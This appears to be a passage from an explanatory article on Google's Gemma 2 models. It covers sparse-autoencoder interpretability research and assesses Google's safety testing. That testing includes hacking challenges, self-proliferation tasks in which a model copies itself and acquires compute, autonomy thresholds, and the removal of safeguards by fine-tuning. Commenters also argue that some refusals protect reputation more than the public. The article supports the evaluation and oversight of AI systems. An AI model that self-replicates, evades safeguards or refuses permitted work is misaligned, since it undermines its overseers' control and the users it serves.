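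Lieberum and colleagues called the technique immature and noted that researchers had no agreed way to measure an autoencoder's quality. Their main test replaced the model's activations with the autoencoder's copy and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. That shows how much information the copy loses, but an accurate copy can still be made up of features that nobody can interpret or use.

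### What researchers found with it

Other researchers soon tested whether the features were useful, with discouraging results. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) took 500 concepts from the labels of Gemma Scope features and tested methods for detecting each concept in a text and for steering the 2B and 9B models to write about it. An AI judge scored each steered answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. Asking for the concept in the prompt averaged about 0.9, while turning up the matching autoencoder feature averaged less than 0.2.

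On detecting concepts, the autoencoders scored about 0.70, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A much simpler method scored about 0.94. It takes the average activations for texts with the concept and subtracts the average for texts without it. The comparison was a little unfair to the autoencoders, because the simple method learned from labelled examples, while Wu and colleagues chose the autoencoders' features by their written descriptions. When they used labelled examples to choose the features too, most of the gap in detection closed, but the gap in steering did not.

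Google DeepMind's own team reached a similar verdict in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan et al., 2025). They tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt not seen in training. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activations, did nearly perfectly. Detectors built on a few autoencoder features did worse on the unfamiliar prompts, and training new autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team, which included several of Gemma Scope's creators, decided to give sparse autoencoders lower priority.

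These are serious results, but both tests favour methods designed to detect something chosen in advance. A probe for harmful intent, for example, detects only harmful intent. The case for autoencoders depends more on their ability to find things nobody thought to look for, which neither test measures well. Smith and colleagues themselves found autoencoders helpful for spotting flaws in their data.

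Researchers may also have been building autoencoders to the wrong standard. For *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 of them on Gemma 2 2B and on Pythia 160M, a much smaller open model, and ran eight kinds of test. Designs that copied the model's internal activity more accurately with the same number of features weren't reliably better at practical tasks. One design copied slightly less accurately but was much better at keeping separate concepts apart. The poor results with Gemma Scope may therefore partly reflect the particular way its autoencoders were trained.

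The 2B also became a standard model for tracing how features work together. Gemma Scope included transcoders for it, which resemble autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) introduced software that uses these transcoders to graph which features influenced which others as the model produced an answer. When prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas, for example, the 2B activates features for Texas before it outputs Austin. Users can then suppress the Texas features and see whether the answer changes, which gives stronger evidence of what those features do than a plausible label. However, the graph describes a replacement model built from transcoders, which imitates the 2B imperfectly.

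### One small family of models

Gemma 2's convenience made it popular with researchers, but that popularity also narrowed the range of models they studied. A result from the 2B and 9B may depend on their size, on soft-capping or on how one team trained the autoencoders. Almost all of Gemma Scope covers the pretrained models, whereas the public uses tuned models, which are also involved in most of the behaviour that worries safety researchers. *SAEBench* included Pythia, and Anthropic's software also works with a small Llama model, but these models are far smaller than the systems people now rely on. A method that fails on Gemma 2 could work on a model with richer internal concepts, and a neat circuit in the 2B might have no counterpart in a model a hundred times its size.

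Google partly addressed this in 2025 with Gemma Scope 2, which provides autoencoders and transcoders for the whole Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Researchers can now check whether a finding holds across a hundredfold range of sizes, though still only within one company's models. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, from May 2026, uses Gemma Scope 2 to study how further training changes a model. One paper doesn't show how many researchers have moved on, but those starting a new project have little reason to choose Gemma 2 unless they need to compare their results with work from 2024 and 2025.

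## How thorough were the safety disclosures, and was it risky to release the weights?

Google tested Gemma 2 for a wider range of dangerous abilities than Meta tested in Llama 3.1, and it published most of the scores. But it published no test of what the model can do after someone has retrained it to cause harm, which is the most important test for an open-weight model. The published scores still suggest that releasing the weights carried little risk, though Google's own reason for thinking so is weak.

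### What the 27B could do

In the hacking tests, the 27B model had to break into a simulated server and retrieve a secret piece of text. The Gemma Team used InterCode-CTF, a public set of fairly easy challenges; a harder set that Google DeepMind had written; and challenges based on Hack the Box, a training site for security professionals.

The team also tested for self-proliferation, a model's ability to copy itself to other machines and obtain the computing power to keep the copies running. It set 10 tasks, such as installing an open-source language model on a cloud server, and split them into 45 milestones to give credit for partial progress. The table shows the results from *Gemma 2* beside those of two closed Google models.

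| Test | Gemma 2 27B | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF | 34 of 76 | 28 of 76 | 62 of 76 |
| Google DeepMind's hacking set | 1 of 13 | 3 of 13 | 4 of 13 |
| Hack the Box | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Self-proliferation, whole tasks | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Self-proliferation, milestones | 22 of 45 | 16 of 45 | 25 of 45 |

The 27B model failed even the easiest self-proliferation task, installing a Bitcoin wallet. The team also estimated how much expert help it would have needed to complete all ten tasks, measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The estimate was 12,462 bits, about 13 per cent more than for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

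The 27B solved far more of the easy hacking challenges than CodeGemma 7B, a programming model from the first Gemma generation that solved 12. CodeGemma is about a quarter of the size, so the new training methods can't explain all of the improvement. The 27B was close to guessing on most of the test sets for spotting security flaws in code, but it scored 72 per cent on one called SecretPatch, where Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 67.

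These are poor hacking results, but they are about as good as Gemini 1.0 Ultra's. Google's *Response to Request for Comment* (2024), sent to a US government agency in March, gave Ultra as an example of a model that outsiders could use only through a company's servers, which lets the company filter content and limit use. Three months later, Google released the weights of a model with similar scores and kept no such control over it.

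Paid study participants liked talking to the 27B model, and 80 per cent reported a personal connection with it, compared with 82 per cent for Gemini 1.5 Pro. It was no better than the Gemini models at persuading people to take risky actions such as clicking a suspicious link. It did not reliably increase donations to charity, and it failed to move people towards false answers, whereas human persuaders succeeded.

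### Memorised training text

A language model can sometimes reproduce passages from its training text, including private details. The revised report, unlike the June version, has a section on this. The team gave each model 50 tokens from a training document and checked whether it continued with the next 50. All three sizes reproduced them exactly less than 0.1 per cent of the time, well below the rate for the first Gemma models. Even with near-copies included, the rate was below the first models' rate for exact copies.

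If the 27B model could reproduce just one in every thousand 100-token passages from its training set, that would still be 130 million passages. Google's scanning tool found no highly sensitive personal data in the text the models reproduced, and less sensitive personal data in 0.00026 per cent of it. The team thinks that figure is probably too high, because the tool ignores context and produces false positives.

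But the test used only one kind of prompt, and someone trying to extract data would try others. Google had warned in its March comment that people can easily extract data from open models. The section is good evidence that Gemma 2 memorises less than its predecessors, but weaker evidence about what a determined attacker could extract.

### What Google left out

Google DeepMind tested the models' knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, mostly with multiple-choice questions from an internal set. It described their knowledge as "low" but gave no score, so readers can't tell whether the models were guessing or just knew less than an expert, and can't compare Gemma 2 with other models. Publishing a score would not have helped anyone build a weapon, though Google had good reason to keep the questions themselves private.

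The result for everyday harms is just as vague. The team sent the models many hostile requests and had people judge whether the answers broke Google's rules on topics such as hate speech, sexual content and dangerous instructions. It reported that the violation rate was "significantly lower overall", but did not give the rate or name the model used for comparison.

The missing retraining test is a bigger problem. Users can weaken or remove an open model's safeguards, so a test of the model as Google shipped it may understate what it will do after users modify it. Google knew this and, in its March comment, described fine-tuning the first Gemma models to behave as badly as possible to find the "upper bound" of the danger. Google's *Building Open Models Responsibly in the Gemini Era* (2024) also set out a higher bar for Gemma than for the company's proprietary models, because open models have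 fewer protections after release.

*Gemma 2* describes no such test. The team says it ran its dangerous-capability evaluations on the instruction-tuned models, which Google had trained to avoid harmful answers. It also says its approach reflected the one for Gemma 1, so it may have repeated the retraining test without reporting it. That would be an odd omission, since the result would have been Google's best evidence for releasing the weights.

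Some of the published figures should also be read with care. On RealToxicity, which measures how toxic a model's continuations of a text are, the average rose from 8.04 for Gemma 1.1 7B to 8.25 for the new 9B and 8.84 for the 27B. These increases are small, and the team gives no margin of error. The 2B worsened more on a similar test, ToxiGen, scoring 48.32 on Google's *Model Page*, compared with 29.64 for the previous 2B. The two larger models improved considerably on several bias tests, such as Winogender, which checks for gender stereotypes about jobs. The team published all these scores without discussing them.

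The team also had people compare answers to safety-related prompts from Gemma 2 and from GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model. Counting a tie as half a win, Gemma 2 scored 57.5 per cent for the 2B, 57.8 for the 9B and 55 for the 27B, compared with 42.8 for Gemma 1.1 7B. The 9B's figures contain a mistake, because its 48.2 per cent wins, 19.2 per cent ties and 28.3 per cent losses add up to only 95.7. This probably doesn't matter, since the score would still be 57.8 if the missing 4.3 per cent were all losses, and higher if any were wins or ties.

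### What outsiders made of it

Few people outside Google wrote about Gemma 2's safety testing. On launch day a Hacker News user, luke-stanley, asked the developers whether their work against self-proliferation had made the models worse at helping people set up their own language model. A member of the Gemma team passed on a reply from the team's safety lead, Ludovic Peran, who said the models had completed none of the 10 self-proliferation tasks and so had limited abilities.

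That was true, but it didn't answer the question. Google might have limited the models' ability on purpose, or the models might not have been good enough. The difference matters for open weights because people can remove a restriction more easily than they can add a missing skill. The user asked again, this time whether Google had to restrict the training data or tune the ability away, and nobody from the team replied.

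One user wanted to know what Google counted as "unsafe", a term the team doesn't define, when it filtered the training text. Another saw no point in a model refusing to explain things anyone could find with a search engine or see in a television documentary. A third replied that a search engine only points to what already exists, while a chatbot seems to be telling you the harmful thing itself, which is bad for a company selling a helpful assistant. On that view, some refusals protect Google's reputation more than they protect the public.

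The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), the most prominent outside assessment of AI companies that year, barely covered Gemma. Seven experts graded six companies on their safety practices, giving Google DeepMind a D+ overall, second to Anthropic's C, and a C for assessing risks. But the evidence on Google DeepMind's testing concerned Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the comparison of protections against harmful fine-tuning mentions only that Gemma's weights are public.

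The reviewers criticised Meta for publishing the weights of its most advanced models, because malicious users can remove the safeguards, but they didn't make this complaint about Google. Gemma 2 27B's safeguards were just as removable, though the model was far smaller than Llama 3.1 405B, the Meta model the reviewers had in mind, and could do less damage without them.

The index is more useful for comparing the two companies' tests. The Future of Life Institute recorded that Meta had tested Llama 3.1 for help with cyberattacks and with chemical and biological weapons, but not for autonomy or persuasion, both of which Google tested in Gemma 2. Meta's tests were more thorough in other ways. It had 62 of its staff attempt hacking challenges with and without the model, and gave pairs of people six hours to plan a chemical or biological attack, some with the model's help and some without. Trials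 like these measure how much a model helps a person, which a multiple-choice exam can't measure.

Meta also ran one set of cyber tests on a version trained to be helpful without the usual safety training. The institute noted that Meta didn't mention this step when describing its human trials, and said the step "would be critical for an open weights model". The same criticism applies to all of Google's tests on Gemma 2.

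Gemma 2 did well in the one independent test that covered it directly. MLCommons, an industry body that develops benchmarks, sends chatbots prompts that a malicious or vulnerable person might write, and uses other AI models to count the answers that break its rules. In MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, Gemma 2 9B was one of four systems out of 15 to receive a grade of "Very Good", which means it gave less than half as many rule-breaking answers as a reference built from the best small open-weight models. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and both Llama 3.1 models received "Good". This supports Google's finding that people preferred Gemma's answers to GPT-4o's on safety prompts.

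Google had supported MLCommons' work on safety benchmarks, so the test wasn't wholly independent of Google, but it graded Gemini below Gemma, which makes it unlikely that the test was rigged in Google's favor. The greater limitation is that MLCommons used single, artificial prompts and tested the 9B model as Google released it. MLCommons graded the same model only "Good" in French, perhaps because the tuning was English-only and the safety training did not carry over fully to other languages.

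### Google's case for release

The Gemma Team argued that the release would have "a negligible effect on the overall risk landscape" because larger and more powerful open models already existed. This is an argument from marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people can already do. Within its limits, the argument is sound, since a weaker model makes little difference to a criminal who can download a better one.

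Google's argument that the release added little risk because better open models already existed fits badly with the rest of the technical report, which cites the Chatbot Arena to call the 27B the best open model. Both claims can be true, since the Arena and the benchmarks ranked the models differently. But people wanted Gemma 2 because it ran on modest hardware, so a fair estimate of marginal risk would compare it with the models they could already run on that hardware, and it was a real improvement over those.

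Google also argued that it had received no reports of malicious use of Gemma. This was weak evidence, because the first Gemma models had been out for only four months and people could run them privately, where Google couldn't see what they were doing. The team said it monitored for misuse and gave an email address for reports, but successful scammers are unlikely to report their own misuse. In its March comment, Google had acknowledged signs of misuse of some open models and called for better ways to track how people use them.

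The team accepted that there is "inherent risk to an irreversible release". A company can't recall millions of downloaded copies of a faulty model the way it can withdraw one from its own servers, and people may find ways to improve those copies. In the same comment, Google cited research finding that most of the cheap improvements it surveyed, such as better prompting and extra tools, raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Google therefore had to consider what Gemma 2 might later be able to do, as well as what it could do in June 2024.

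Google tried to make responsible use easier. Its developer toolkit includes software for comparing models' answers, inspecting prompts and building safety filters from a few examples. Alongside the 2B model, Nanda and colleagues announced the ShieldGemma filters, which check users' prompts and models' answers for harmful content. These tools can help a company that wants a well-behaved chatbot, but they are optional, and someone who wants a badly behaved one will leave them out.

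### If every developer argues the same way

An objection to the marginal-risk argument that is harder to answer is that every developer can use it. If each new open model were 3 per cent more capable of causing harm than the best one already available, each developer could truthfully call its own contribution negligible. Yet after 24 releases, the best open model would be twice as dangerous. Google made much the same point in March, when it warned that developers could raise the total risk by neglecting the "cumulative effect of deployments". It also warned that they might release models on a "false premise of limited marginal risk", since some abilities appear only after wide use.

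The objection is weaker when the model is less capable than the best one available, as the 27B was on most benchmarks. But in its comment, Google also asked developers to explain in their published reports why a release creates no new or marginal risk. For Gemma 2, Google gave a one-sentence explanation that did not compare dangerous capabilities with those of rival open models.

The Catalyst's *Google releases new ‘open’ AI models with a focus on safety* noted that the 2B appeared shortly after the US Commerce Department had endorsed open models. The endorsement came in a July 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the agency to which Google had sent its comment. The NTIA found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights, but also too little to rule out restrictions later, and it wanted the government to watch for growing risks.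 These findings support Google's decision to release the weights more than its reasoning, because monitoring is needed when nobody can be sure that the marginal risk will stay small.

The best argument for releasing Gemma 2 is that it wasn't very capable. It couldn't install a Bitcoin wallet, so it was a long way from being able to spread by itself, whatever other models existed. Retraining could have removed its refusals, but the model would have had to become much more capable to pass tests that the much stronger Gemini 1.5 Pro also failed. The evidence is weakest on biological and chemical weapons, where Google published no score and the danger is that the model could help a person, not that it could act alone.

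Judging a model by its own abilities rather than its rivals' requires fixed limits. Google published some in its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, a month before Gemma 2's launch. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the framework defines levels of ability in autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research at which a model may need extra protection. A model reaches the autonomy level if it can acquire resources and use them to run copies of itself on rented hardware. Google planned to have the framework in place by early 2025.

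Google probably didn't formally apply the framework to Gemma 2, and the team doesn't mention it. The published results put the 27B model well below the framework's level for autonomy and probably below its level for automated cyberattacks. They don't show whether the model reaches two other levels, which cover significantly helping an amateur carry out a serious cyberattack or make a known biological weapon. The team also reports no test of the model's ability to do AI research. Because the framework counts abilities a model could gain through foreseeable fine-tuning, a full assessment would have needed to test for those too, and the report includes no such test.

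Google's March 2025 report on Gemma 3 does refer to the framework but gives fewer results. Google reasoned that thorough tests of a more capable model often provide enough assurance about a weaker one, and reserved detailed dangerous-capability tests for models that might pose a higher risk. This reasoning makes sense for skills, since a small model is unlikely to hack better than a large one from the same company. It works less well for safeguards, because Google can put filters around its closed models but not around downloaded weights.

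Two years after Gemma 2, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave Google DeepMind a C, behind Anthropic and OpenAI. The reviewers asked it to make its safety thresholds measurable and to say who inside the company can stop a release. They also found that Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models came close to a danger limit. Some now make pausing depend on what their competitors do.
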